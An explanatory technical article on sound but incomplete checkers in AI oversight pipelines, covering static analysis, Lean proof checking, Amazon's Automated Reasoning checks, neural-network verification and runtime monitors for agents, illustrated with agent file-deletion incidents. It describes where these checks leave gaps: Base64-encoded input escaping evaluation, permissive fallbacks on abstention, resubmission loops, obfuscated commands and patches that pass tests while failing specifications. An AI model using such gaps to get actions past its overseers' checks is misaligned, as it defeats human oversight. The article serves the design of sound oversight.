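# Sound but incomplete checkers in AI oversight pipelines

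## What a checker can answer and what soundness means

An oversight pipeline is a series of checks that an AI system's action or output must pass before it takes effect or, during training, before it earns reward. Each checker in the pipeline examines a single item, such as a command, a program or an answer, and can return a verdict. A checker is sound but incomplete when every verdict it gives is reliable but it often gives none. A typical learned classifier, by contrast, always gives an answer but is sometimes wrong.

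In August 2026, a developer asked Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 to back up their system. The model was working as an agent that could run commands on the developer's computer. According to the developer's account in Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent concluded that the backup was in the wrong place and tried to remove it with `rm -rf "/c/Users/harih/"`. That command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation, and this folder was the developer's entire user profile.

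Before the computer runs such a command from an agent, a person or a program has to decide whether to allow it. A person may do this by clicking "approve". On several plans of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a classifier that sees every tool call now does it by default, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

It is not obvious what the decider should look for. The fatal command had valid syntax, and the program and options it named exist. In a harder case from September 2026, a developer reported that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment, treated junctions (pointers to other locations on the disk) as ordinary folders,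 and followed them into live files. The damage depended on where the pointers led. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, so the harm depended on what somebody had meant.

A checker needs a specification, which is a precise statement of the property it tests. "Deletes nothing outside the project folder" is a specification that a program can test if it can inspect the file system. "Does what the user wanted" is not yet precise enough to be one. Once there is a specification, an action is harmful if it violates the specification and harmless if it satisfies it. Even a very good checker can't detect problems that the specification leaves out.

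### Verdicts and error rates

A checker returns pass, reject or abstain. It abstains when it cannot decide, is not confident enough or has run out of time. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-way checker for agents' shell commands. It computes a risk score from the command's structure, the kind of program it calls, the paths it touches and any known attack patterns. The checker returns ALLOW for scores below a lower threshold, DENY for scores at or above an upper threshold, and WARN for scores in between. Only commands marked WARN can go on to a language model for judgment.

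The fallback determines what happens to an item when a checker abstains. It can be a fixed rule that either lets the item through (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed). It can also be escalation, which sends the item to a more resource-intensive checker or to a person.

A checker is sound in passing if it never passes an item that violates the specification. It is sound in rejecting if it never rejects an item that satisfies the specification. It is incomplete if it fails to give a verdict on some items that have a correct answer. Its coverage is the share of items on which it gives a verdict, and its abstention rate is the remaining share. A soundness claim also has a trusted base, which is the code and assumptions that must be right for the claim to hold. For example, a checker that compares folder paths may assume that a folder is located where its path indicates. A junction breaks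 that assumption, so the guarantee no longer holds.

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. A checker that abstains on everything is sound in both directions but useless. University of Maryland's *Static Analysis* (2024), a set of lecture slides, likewise notes that a bug-finding tool that flags everything never misses a bug, and one that flags nothing never raises a false alarm. A claim of soundness therefore means little without a coverage figure.

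For checkers that make mistakes, the numbers that matter are the miss rate, which is the share of harmful items that get through, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless items that the pipeline blocks. Combined scores can hide the miss rate. Liu and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.91% for their full system and an F1 of 85.64%, where F1 blends the share of harmful commands caught with the share of alarms that are correct. If the test set holds equal numbers of harmful and harmless commands, then F1 = 2t / (t + 1 + f), where t is the share of harmful commands caught and f is the false-alarm rate. Solving for t gives about 0.76, which means that roughly one harmful command in four got through. A checker with three possible verdicts can therefore still be unsound.

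A guarantee can also hold for rejections alone. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a checker on 9,930 shell commands for 482 installed tools, of which 1,986 were valid. Its two simplest checks test whether the shell's own parser accepts the command and whether the named program exists on the system. These two never rejected a valid command, so their rejections were sound, but their passes were far from sound because they missed exactly half of the invalid commands. Adding a third check, which compares the command's options with the tool's help text, raised the share of invalid commands caught to 95.8%. However, the checker then also rejected 198 valid commands (10.0%), all because it had failed to extract a genuine option from the documentation. The specification in this study is validity, meaning that the command can run as written, and the command that wiped the user profile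 met it.

### Why the word "sound" misleads

The term "soundness" comes from logic, where a system is sound if it proves only true statements. In *From Soundiness to Soundness*, Smaragdakis applies this to program analysis: if the analysis reports P, then P is true. What soundness guarantees therefore depends on what the tool reports. A program verifier reports that a program has no errors of some kind, so a sound verifier misses none. A bug finder reports that a particular bug is real, so a sound bug finder reports only real bugs but may miss any number of others.

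The two guarantees run in opposite directions, as in the title of a 2014 blog post, *A sound bug finder is an unsound correctness prover*. Smaragdakis derives a companion result from the contrapositive. If certification implies that a program has no bug, then every buggy program goes uncertified, so a sound verifier is also a complete bug finder.

Specialists disagree on which sense is the default. In *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, Xie, Naik and colleagues define soundness for bug detection as the ability to detect all errors of a certain class. They therefore call dynamic analyses, which run a program and watch it, unsound "almost by definition". Smaragdakis counts most dynamic analyses as bug detectors, which are sound when all their warnings are true. Two experts can therefore agree on everything a race detector does and still disagree on whether it is sound.

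"False positive" also has opposite meanings in different papers. Kiniry, Morkan and Denby use it for an error that a Java checking tool missed, while Althoubi uses it for a valid command that the checker flagged. Anyone buying or reviewing a "sound" checker should ask which of its verdicts is guaranteed to be correct.

All four combinations exist in familiar tools. The table counts an error message as a rejection and the absence of one as a pass.

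| Sound in passing? | Sound in rejecting? | Tool | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | `bash -n`, the shell's syntax check | Whether a command parses |
| Yes | No | The Java compiler's definite-assignment check | Whether a variable always has a value before the program reads it |
| No | Yes | A fuzzer, which runs a program on many generated inputs | Whether the program can crash |
| No | No | ESC/Java | Whether a Java program can hit common runtime errors |

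The Java row is an example of a checker refusing a safe program. The rules in Oracle's *Chapter 16. Definite Assignment* require a program to assign a variable on every possible path before reading it. With narrow exceptions, they ignore the values of expressions. Suppose a program sets `n` to 5, then sets `k` to 3 if `n > 2`, then prints `k`. The variable `k` always gets a value, but the compiler must refuse the program because its rules treat `n > 2` as if it could be true or false.

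The same thing happens with a true-or-false variable `flag`. The compiler accepts a program that sets `k` to 3 "if `flag`" and to 4 "else". If the programmer replaces "else" with a separate "if not `flag`", the program behaves identically, but the compiler must reject it. The two separate tests create an apparent path on which both fail, and the rules cannot exclude it.

ESC/Java, an experimental checker from Compaq's research laboratory, can by design both miss real errors and warn about correct code. It translates each routine of a program into logical formulas, passes them to an automatic theorem prover, and prints a warning wherever the prover fails to find a proof. Flanagan, Leino and colleagues (2002) explain in *Extended Static Checking for Java* that the tool examines one routine at a time, so it can warn about a value that the rest of the program never lets occur. By default it follows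 a loop for only one and a half rounds, so it misses errors that first appear later. Following loops for five rounds doubled the running time on one large program and produced no new genuine warnings. They argue that insisting on either kind of soundness is "mistaken on engineering grounds", and that a checker succeeds if it finds enough errors to justify the effort of using it. That standard is reasonable for a tool that helps programmers find bugs before release, but less reassuring when a pass lets an agent delete a folder.

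A tool's classification can also change without any change to its code, because it depends on how people interpret the output. A fuzzer that finds no crash has not shown that there is none, so its silence is better read as an abstention than as a pass. On that reading, the fuzzer is sound in both directions. The Java compiler's error strictly means that a variable is not *definitely* assigned. This amounts to "cannot tell", and the compiler fails closed by rejecting the program. Smaragdakis remarks that an analysis's claim is often "only in the mind of its user". Whoever connects a tool to a pipeline therefore decides what its silence means, and a careless decision can destroy a soundness guarantee.

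### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, rules out a checker in the top row of the table for properties like "never deletes the user's files". The theorem concerns properties of what programs do when they run, rather than how their text looks. Such a property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. For any non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether the program has it.

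A shell script is a program, so the same argument applies. Suppose a script runs a program p, which can be any program that touches no files, and then deletes the home folder. The script deletes the folder if and only if p finishes. A perfect checker for deletion could therefore tell, for every such p, whether it finishes. That is the halting problem, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it. The slides from the University of Maryland apply the same reduction to a narrower property, showing that a perfect checker of array bounds could also solve the halting problem.

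The theorem does not apply to `bash -n`, because whether a command parses depends only on its text. Nor does it stop a checker from settling particular cases, and a command that only lists the files in a folder is easy to certify. Whether a Java program ever reads a variable too early is undecidable, so the language specification instead requires a stricter property of the text that a compiler can always compute. Programmers accept that the compiler will occasionally reject a program that would never have read a variable too early. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, which no real computer has, but checking every state of a real machine is so far out of reach that this exception makes little practical difference.

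What the theorem does exclude is a checker that, for a non-trivial property of what arbitrary programs do, is always right, always decisive and always finished. Something has to give, and a designer can choose what:

- The checker can abstain. Smaragdakis describes a "defensive" analysis of Java programs that reports the possible values of a variable only when it can guarantee that the list is full. It gives an answer for about 40% of the variables in realistic programs and leaves the rest open.
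- It can run without limit, searching for a proof that may not exist. No pipeline can wait forever, so in practice somebody sets a time limit and the endless run becomes a timeout, which is an abstention with a different cause.
- It can guess, and accept some misses, some false alarms or both.

Replacing a guess with an abstention can make a checker miss errors even when its test results don't show it. Althoubi's checker did poorly on options written as several letters behind a single dash, which may be one option or a bundle of short ones. When it abstained on those and let the commands through, false alarms fell from 10.0% to 7.0%, and it still caught 95.8% of invalid commands. The catch rate didn't fall because none of the invalid commands in the test contained a made-up option of that form. If an agent invents such an option, the checker will let it through.

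### Ten thousand proposed actions

In an example with invented figures, an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful and 9,900 harmless. A checker that is sound in passing examines each action by searching for a proof that it satisfies the specification, so it either certifies the action or abstains, and never rejects. It certifies 6,930 of the harmless actions (70%) and none of the harmful ones. It abstains on the other 3,070 actions, in 2,770 cases because it cannot decide and in 300 because it reaches its time limit.

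| Result | Actions | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 6,930 | 6,930 | 0 | 0% |
| Abstain: cannot decide | 2,770 | 2,710 | 60 | 2.2% |
| Abstain: timeout | 300 | 260 | 40 | 13.3% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,900 | 100 | 1.0% |

The checker's coverage is 69.3%, and its selective risk, meaning the error rate on the items it judged, is zero. An auditor who looked only at the certified actions would find no errors.

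All 100 harmful actions are among the 3,070 abstentions, so the harmful share rises from 1% to 3.3%. This rise is unavoidable for a checker of this kind, because it removes only harmless actions and leaves every harmful one. Certifying more harmless actions raises the share further. If the checker certified 90% of them instead of 70%, only 1,090 actions would remain, and 9.2% of those would be harmful.

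The 13% among timeouts, by contrast, does not follow from arithmetic. It rests on the assumption that actions that take long to analyze are more often harmful than actions the checker simply cannot decide. That is plausible for shell commands, because people who hide a command's effect tend to wrap it in layers that are slow to unpack. Liu and colleagues' checker similarly treats nesting typical of obfuscation as a sign of risk, and it denies a command outright if the parser fails on it and it contains high-risk elements. In another setting, slow items might simply be long, and timeouts would then be no more likely to be harmful than the other abstentions.

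At this point, the pipeline's miss rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on what the fallback does with the 3,070.

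## Checking before the action: static analysis and proof checking

A checker that certifies 6,930 of 10,000 actions and never certifies a harmful one has to account for every possible outcome of an action without running it. Static analysis does this by examining the text of a program. The main theory behind sound static analysis is abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot formalized in the late 1970s.

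### Computing with every possible value at once

Abstract interpretation replaces each value in a program with a set that is simple to compute with and certain to contain the real value. For numbers, the set can be an interval. The analysis then works as follows:

1. Give each input a set that covers everything it could be.
2. For each operation, compute a set that covers every result the operation could produce.
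3. Where two paths through the program meet, take a set that covers both.
4. Compare the resulting sets with the specification. Pass the program if no value in them violates it, and otherwise abstain.

Let γ(a) be the set of real values that an abstract value a stands for, let f be an operation, and let f# be its abstract version. The analysis must satisfy f(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(f#(a)) for every operation. The final sets then contain every real outcome, so the program is safe if those sets are safe. The sets may also contain values that never occur, and a single unsafe one can keep a safe program from passing.

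Suppose x can be anything from 0 to 10. A program sets y to x, computes z = x − y, and uses z as a position in a list, which must not be negative. z is always 0, so the program is safe. But the rule for subtracting intervals is [a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c], so the analysis computes [0, 10] − [0, 10] = [−10, 10]. Because that range includes negative numbers, the analysis abstains. The subtraction rule gives the exact range for two unrelated numbers between 0 and 10, but the analysis did not record that y equals x. "Relational" analyses record facts of that kind and would certify this program, but they take more time and memory.

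The analysis also loses precision where paths meet. If k is 3 on one path and 8 on the other, the smallest interval covering both is [3, 8]. That interval contains 5, so the analysis can't rule out a division by zero when the program later divides by k − 5.

Loops raise a different problem, because the analysis might never finish. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and a loop adds 1 for each file in a folder. The analysis gets [0, 0], then [0, 1], then [0, 2], and if the number of files is unknown, the interval grows forever. Widening prevents this by comparing the intervals from successive rounds and moving any bound that is still growing straight to infinity, so [0, 1] becomes [0, ∞). Another round changes nothing, so the analysis stops. It always ends because each bound can jump to infinity only once.

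Widening loses precision. If the specification allows a script to delete at most 500 files, an analysis that has widened the number of deletions to [0, ∞) cannot certify the script, even if the folder holds only twelve files. Another pass without widening sometimes recovers the lost precision. For example, if the loop runs only while the counter is below 100, that pass gives [0, 100]. If the program contains no such limit, the range stays at [0, ∞).

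### A script that must stay inside one folder

The same method can check that a script deletes nothing outside `/work/project`. Instead of intervals, the analysis can use sets of paths, such as "exactly this path", "anything inside this folder" and "any path". It passes the script if, at every deletion, the set of possible paths lies inside the project folder.

| Script | Certified? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
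| `rm -rf /work/project/build` | Yes | The path is fixed and lies inside the folder |
| `for f in a b c; do rm "/work/project/tmp/$f.log"; done` | Yes | `f` has three possible values, and all three paths lie inside |
| `cd /work/project && rm -rf build` | Yes | `rm` runs only if the change of folder succeeded |
| `cd /work/project; rm -rf build` | No | If `cd` fails, `rm` deletes `build` in whatever folder the agent was in |
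| `rm -rf "$DIR/build"` | No | `DIR` comes from outside the script; if it is empty, the path is `/build` |
| `rm -rf "/work/project/$NAME"` | No | `NAME` could be `../other`, which leads out of the folder |
| `python cleanup.py` | No | The effect depends on another program, which the analysis would have to examine too |

Most of the uncertified scripts would usually do no harm. The version with the semicolon, for example, deletes the right folder whenever the project folder exists. In the running example, scripts like these could easily make up most of the 2,970 harmless actions on which the checker abstains.

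Some uncertified scripts are always safe. Suppose a script stops if `NAME` is empty, is `..` or contains a slash, and otherwise deletes `/work/project/$NAME`. No value of `NAME` can then lead outside `/work/project`. But an analysis that tracks only folders cannot represent "a name without a slash", so it abstains. A designer can extend the analysis to represent such sets of names, but this makes the checker slower and more complicated.

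Even the certified scripts are safe only if no link, such as a junction, leads out of the folder. An analysis that assumed any folder might contain such a link would certify almost nothing. An analysis that first checks the disk for links can certify more, but the disk may change between the check and the deletion.

### Checking a proof instead of finding one

A static analyzer has to find its own argument that a program is safe, but a pipeline can instead require whoever proposes an action to supply the argument. In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from fixed rules. This check is mechanical even when the proof is very hard to find. In November 2026, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified an AI-found proof of a problem from 1859 one day after the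 proof was released (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Proof checking suits oversight because the kernel's verdict does not depend on the honesty or skill of the proof's author, so an untrusted model can search for the proof. Overseers must still trust the statement, the axioms and the kernel, which can have bugs. A missing proof counts only as an abstention, since the statement may still be true.

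The pipeline must stop the proof's author from changing the statement to be proved. Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, freeze the statement before their system, EasyProver, sees it. They accept a proof only if it compiles without `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and uses only axioms from an approved list. EasyProver can also soundly reject a statement by proving its negation. On 600 tasks from an industrial verification suite, it proved 588 statements, refuted 9 and left 3 open.

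In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a proof for a Rust function that reverses the digits of a 32-bit integer and returns 0 if the result is too large. They translate the function into Lean, where its loop becomes a recursive function and any arithmetic that would overflow returns a failure. The theorem states that for every permitted input, the function finishes and returns the answer the specification requires.

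The hard part is finding a loop invariant, a fact that holds before every round of the loop. Here the invariant is that the remaining digits and the result so far are both non-negative, and that continuing the loop leads to the right answer. Once the invariant is found, the rest of the proof is mostly routine. Claude Opus 5.5 found the invariant and wrote the proof, about 150 lines, in roughly two minutes.

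### How much models can prove

Opus 5.5 also proved all 1,325 theorems about the 1,007 programs in VeriContest, a benchmark of competitive-programming problems. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, the best model had proved 13.95% of the problems. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier model got one attempt per problem in Verus, a different verification language, while Opus 5.5 could run Lean without limit and submit up to 40 times. But when Serbanuta and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 the Verus task on the 50 problems with the longest reference proofs, it failed on only one, so the switch to Lean probably explains little of the gain.

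Ganguly and colleagues got a much lower figure on new material. They had models write Rust programs and 11,533 candidate specifications for them, then ran EasyProver on a sample of 2,000 specifications for up to 30 minutes each. It proved 1,054 (52.7%), including 84.1% of the statements about edge cases and 31.0% of the explicit contracts. The same system had solved 669 of 672 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of university competition mathematics. Much of the extra difficulty comes from machine arithmetic, because a proof has to show that no overflow or out-of-range index can happen.

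EasyProver's 52.7% coverage looks like a better guide for a pipeline than the VeriContest result. Every VeriContest problem had an existing proof, so its specifications were known to be provable, and Opus 5.5 had up to three hours for each theorem. In a pipeline, nobody knows in advance whether an agent's proposed action is safe. Some of the statements EasyProver left open may be false, in which case its coverage of the true ones is higher than 52.7%.

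### What the specifications leave out

In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, Tan (2026) identifies writing the specification and finding the proof as two laborious steps in verification. In one mathematics project, a team of experts needed a month just to state a key theorem in Lean. Models have now made many proofs easy to find, which leaves the specification as the weak point.

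*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) provides formal specifications for 500 real software issues. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib was cutting off parts of some histograms. The specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the requirement about the sides, there would be a valid proof that a program that always returned an enormous box met the specification.

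Claude Opus 4.8's patches passed the hidden tests for 85.0% of the issues. Language-model auditors then searched for inputs on which a patch behaved differently from the reference fix. Nearly a third of the passing patches failed this audit, which lowered the figure to 58.2%. That may overstate the number of real faults, since an issue doesn't always specify what should happen on every input. When given a correct formal specification, the model resolved about 95% of the issues.

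Asking the model to write its own specification brought no improvement. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit against five criteria. The most common fault, found in 42.5%, was failing to cover all the behavior that the issue required. Errors about the functions they did cover were rarer, with 13.1% ruling out correct behavior. An incomplete specification can be accurate in every line and still let a bad patch through. The specification "Deletes nothing outside the project folder" has the same weakness, because it permits an agent to delete the only copy of a week's work inside the folder.

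Translation between formal languages adds a risk because the Lean kernel would accept a proof of a mistranslated specification as readily as a proof of a correct one. Serbanuta and colleagues had to restate all 1,007 VeriContest specifications before translating them into Lean. Test suites validated 658 of the restated versions. For the other 349, an agent reviewed 169 individually, the researchers checked 2 by another method, and the agent reviewed a sample of 40 from the remaining 178. None were found to be wrong or weakened, but 138 got neither a complete test nor an individual review.

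### Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks as part of Bedrock, its service for building applications on AI models. The checks use formal logic to test whether an answer in ordinary text agrees with a written policy, such as a company's rules on parental leave. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, language models translate the question and answer into logic, and a solver then compares the translation with the policy's rules. A solver is a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all hold together.

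Suppose a rule makes full-time employees with more than 12 months of service eligible for leave. A user writes that they are full-time and have 18 months of service, and the chatbot replies that they are eligible. The translation has two premises, full-time status and 18 months of service, and one claim, eligibility. The rule and the premises cannot all be true if the claim is false, so the verdict is VALID.

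There are seven possible verdicts. The meanings below follow AWS's *AutomatedReasoningCheckFinding*, a reference page for programmers.

| Verdict | Meaning | What it licenses |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claims follow from the rules and premises | A pass, for the translated parts of the text only |
| INVALID | The claims are false, given the rules and premises | A rejection, or a rewrite that corrects the false claims |
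| SATISFIABLE | The claims could be true or false, depending on further assumptions | No pass yet: ask for the missing condition or add a caveat |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises or rules contain a contradiction | No conclusion: look for a fault in the input or the policy |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | The translating models disagreed too much | No conclusion: ask the user to clarify, or improve the policy's definitions |
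| TOO_COMPLEX | The input exceeded the processing limits | No conclusion: shorten the input or simplify the policy |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text has no translation into logic | No conclusion about that part |

IMPOSSIBLE has to be a separate verdict because anything follows from a contradiction. If the solver tested only whether the claims follow, a policy with two conflicting rules could make every answer VALID.

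The difference between INVALID and SATISFIABLE is easy to get wrong when writing a policy, because people read an unstated "only" into a rule without noticing, while the solver uses just the rules it has. In an example from AWS's *Validate your Automated Reasoning policy test results*, the policy gives parental leave to employees with at least one year of service, a chatbot tells someone with three months that they qualify, and the verdict is INVALID. That verdict requires a rule that *only* employees with at least one year of service qualify. The 12-month rule above doesn't cover anyone else, so the solver would have to return SATISFIABLE for an employee with three months.

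AWS says that the solver's validation is mathematically sound if the translation is correct, but that the translation may contain errors. To catch these errors, AWS has several models translate the same text independently and uses the share that agree as a confidence score. Customers can require more agreement, which produces more abstentions and fewer wrong verdicts. Some errors can still get through, because several models can misread a sentence in the same way.

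A correct translation can also be incomplete. AWS gives the example "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may come out as VALID if the policy has no variable for whether a note is fake. The result will probably list the fake note as untranslated, so a pipeline has to check that list as well as the verdict. AWS's severity order for combining several findings into one result leaves out TOO_COMPLEX and NO_TRANSLATIONS, so a pipeline needs its own rule for those.

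According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks report findings but never block anything. They don't protect against prompt injection, which is text planted to manipulate a model. If part of a submission is encoded, for example in Base64, the checks may fail to evaluate the whole submission, including the plain text. A pipeline that passes anything not marked INVALID would therefore be easy to evade.

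When Amazon made the checks generally available in August 2025, it advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy". Accuracy does not measure how many wrong answers get through. If 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, a checker that passes everything is 99% accurate and misses every error. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, a 2025 paper by Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, reports soundness above 99% for a system with the same two-step design, meaning that the system very rarely found text valid when it was not. This measure is more useful, but it is still an error rate measured on benchmarks, so the whole system is better treated as a very accurate learned checker than as a sound one.

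### Certifying a neural network

Intervals can also certify the output of a neural network. For an image classifier, a verifier can check whether slight changes to the pixels could change the answer. It replaces each pixel with an interval, carries the intervals through the network's layers, and gets a range for each label's score. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no permitted change can alter the answer. If the ranges overlap, the bounds may be loose, for the same reason that x − x came out as [−10, 10]. Stronger verifiers then split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately, until they find a proof or a counterexample or run out of time.

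*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. SuperSimple, a baseline that computes bounds without splitting, proved 544 properties, compared with the winner's 1,982, but it also ran on weaker hardware and had results on fewer benchmarks. Eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a needed counterexample.

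Scale is the main limit, because large language models have billions of parameters. The largest network tested had 138 million. The winner settled all 18 problems on it, but some of those problems allowed only a single pixel to change. The vision transformers, which share their basic design with language models, had at most 76,000 parameters, and the winner settled 123 of 200 problems on them.

The benchmark closest to AI oversight tests small classifiers that could screen messages to a chatbot, for instance to recognize when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier checks whether the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in a box around the paraphrases of a sentence. The winning verifier settled all 1,080 problems and found a violation in 662. Each violation is a point in the box that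 the classifier gets wrong, but that point may not correspond to any sentence a person could write.

### False alarms and abstentions

The standard practical objection to sound analysis is that developers ignore tools that raise too many false alarms. Google's experience supports this objection. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski et al., 2018) describes a 10% limit on "effective false positives" for warnings shown during code review. These are warnings that the developer takes no action on, even if they are technically correct.

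Facebook's experience suggests that whether developers act on warnings depends on when the warnings arrive, as well as on how many are false. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how the company ran its analyzer, Infer, overnight and assigned the warnings to developers. The team believed that fewer than 20% of the warnings were false, yet developers fixed almost none of them. When the same analysis reported warnings during code review, while the author was still working on the change, developers fixed more than 70%.

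If the certifying checker in the running example showed all 3,070 abstentions as warnings, it would fail Google's test, because 2,970 of them (96.7%) would be about harmless actions. To keep false alarms below 10% in a batch with 100 harmful actions, the checker could warn about at most 11 harmless ones. It would have to certify 99.9% of the harmless actions instead of 70%.

More specialized checkers can help, and coding agents might write them. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write a checker that reports a known vulnerability and stops reporting it once the code is fixed, without raising too many false alarms elsewhere. Agents succeeded in 32.3% of attempts on average, and in 45.3% with the best combination of model and tools. These checkers look for particular bugs, so the absence of a report does not guarantee anything about the code.

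The better reply to the objection is that a pipeline doesn't have to show an abstention to anyone as an alarm. Google and Facebook were sending warnings to busy people. A pipeline can send an undecided action to another checker, so that people see only the actions that remain undecided. It can also return the action to the agent with the reason, for example that `rm` will run even if `cd` fails. The agent can then replace the semicolon with `&&` and resubmit the script. This raises coverage without lowering the standard, because the new script has to pass the same analysis. But if the analysis wrongly approves some unsafe scripts, each resubmission is another chance for the agent to submit one of them.

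## Checking during the action: runtime verification

A static analyzer must abstain on `rm -rf "$DIR/build"` because `DIR` could be anything. When the shell is about to run the command, `DIR` has a single value, so a checker that runs at that moment has to consider only that value. Runtime verification applies this idea by having a program called a monitor follow a system while it runs and compare the events with a rule. A monitor needs no model of how the system works, which suits agents built on language models, but its verdicts cover only the run it observes.

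### How a monitor reaches a verdict

The sequence of events so far is called a trace. A monitor is usually a small machine with a fixed number of states. Each event moves it to its next state, and each state has a verdict. For the rule "never send data outside after reading a secret", three states are enough:

| Event | State afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reads a public file | No secret read | Inconclusive |
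| The agent sends an email | No secret read | Inconclusive |
| The agent reads a password file | Secret read | Inconclusive |
| The agent edits a script | Secret read | Inconclusive |
| The agent uploads the script to an outside server | Violated | False |

The monitor stores its current state instead of the whole trace, so the work per event does not grow as the agent keeps running.

Under the standard definition, a monitor's verdict depends on every way the trace could continue. If every continuation satisfies the rule, the verdict is true and the trace is a good prefix. If every continuation violates the rule, the verdict is false and the trace is a bad prefix. Otherwise the verdict is inconclusive. No later event can overturn a true or false verdict, so a correct monitor that sees every event accurately is sound in both directions, and it abstains by returning "inconclusive".

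### Four rules for an agent

Linear temporal logic expresses such rules with operators for time. The examples here use only G, for "always, from now on", and F, for "now or at some later point". The theory treats runs as infinite, because a server or a long-running agent has no planned end.

| Rule | Formula | Can the verdict become true? | Can it become false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never send data outside after reading a secret | G(read → G ¬send) | No | Yes |
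| Eventually finish the task | F finished | Yes | No |
| Eventually answer every request | G(request → F answer) | No | No |
| Answer every request within ten minutes | G(request → F≤10 answer) | No | Yes |

Every trace in which a send follows a secret read is a bad prefix for the rule about secrets. The rule has no good prefix, because an agent that has behaved well for a year can still read a password and send it tomorrow. The rule about finishing has good prefixes but no bad ones, because it holds permanently once the agent finishes, and an agent that hasn't finished can still do so later.

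The third rule has neither kind of prefix. After any trace, the rule is violated if only unanswered requests follow and satisfied if only answers follow. Because both continuations are always possible, *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) concludes that no runtime monitor will ever be useful for this rule.

A ten-minute deadline fixes this, because ten minutes without an answer to a request is a bad prefix. But it makes the rule stricter. An answer in the eleventh minute satisfies the original rule and violates the new one, so someone has to choose the deadline and justify it. The monitor also needs a clock, because if it runs only when the agent acts, it will never detect that the agent has stopped acting.

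For a task that ends, the designer can instead require that no request be open when the agent closes the session. The monitor can then decide whether the agent broke the rule. But an agent that never closes the session never breaks this version of the rule, however many requests it ignores.

### How common the problem is

Rules that can never produce a verdict are fairly common. Bauer and colleagues checked 97 formulas from a standard collection of software specification patterns and found that for 43 of them (44%), the monitor's answer was inconclusive on every trace (cited in Fischer, 2025, *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*).

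Researchers disagree on when to call a rule "monitorable". The weakest definition requires at least one good or bad prefix. A stricter one, from Bauer and colleagues, requires that a verdict remain possible no matter what has happened so far. Suppose a rule requires that either the agent's second event is an approval or the agent writes to its log infinitely often. If the second event is an approval, the verdict is true. If it is anything else, no later event can settle whether the rule holds, and the trace is what Bauer and colleagues call an "ugly" prefix. The rule is therefore monitorable under the weakest definition but not under the stricter one.

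The strict definition is more useful for a pipeline, since a monitor stuck on an ugly prefix keeps running but no longer checks anything. A designer can find in advance the states from which the monitor can reach neither true nor false. The pipeline can then treat entering one of them as a permanent abstention.

### Verdicts without certainty

One remedy is Fischer's monitor, which replaces "inconclusive" with a best guess of true or false and a confidence in that guess. It assumes that the system is a Markov chain with finitely many states, meaning that the chance of each next step depends only on the current state. It also needs a lower limit on the probability of any step that can occur. From the trace, the monitor builds the chain most likely to have produced it, which contains only the states and steps seen so far. In that chain, the probability that the run will satisfy the rule is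 always 0 or 1, and this gives the verdict.

The confidence compares this chain with the best rival that would lead to the opposite verdict. Suppose an agent has answered requests for 500 rounds, and under the rival theory it has at least a 1% chance of falling silent forever in each round. If that theory were true, the chance of the agent answering for all 500 rounds would be at most 0.99^500, or about 0.7%, so the odds against the rival are about 150 to 1. Fischer proves that the verdict eventually becomes correct and that the confidence then grows without limit. But the verdict doesn't show whether that point has come, so the monitor is no longer sound. The Markov assumption is also doubtful for a language-model agent, whose next step can depend on everything in its context.

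Four-valued monitors keep "true" and "false" for final verdicts and split "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false", depending on whether the rule would hold if the run ended now. For the rule about answering requests, the verdict is "presumably false" while a request is open and "presumably true" otherwise. This is useful on a dashboard, but the verdict can change with every event, so a pipeline that blocks on "presumably false" would block every request as soon as it arrived.

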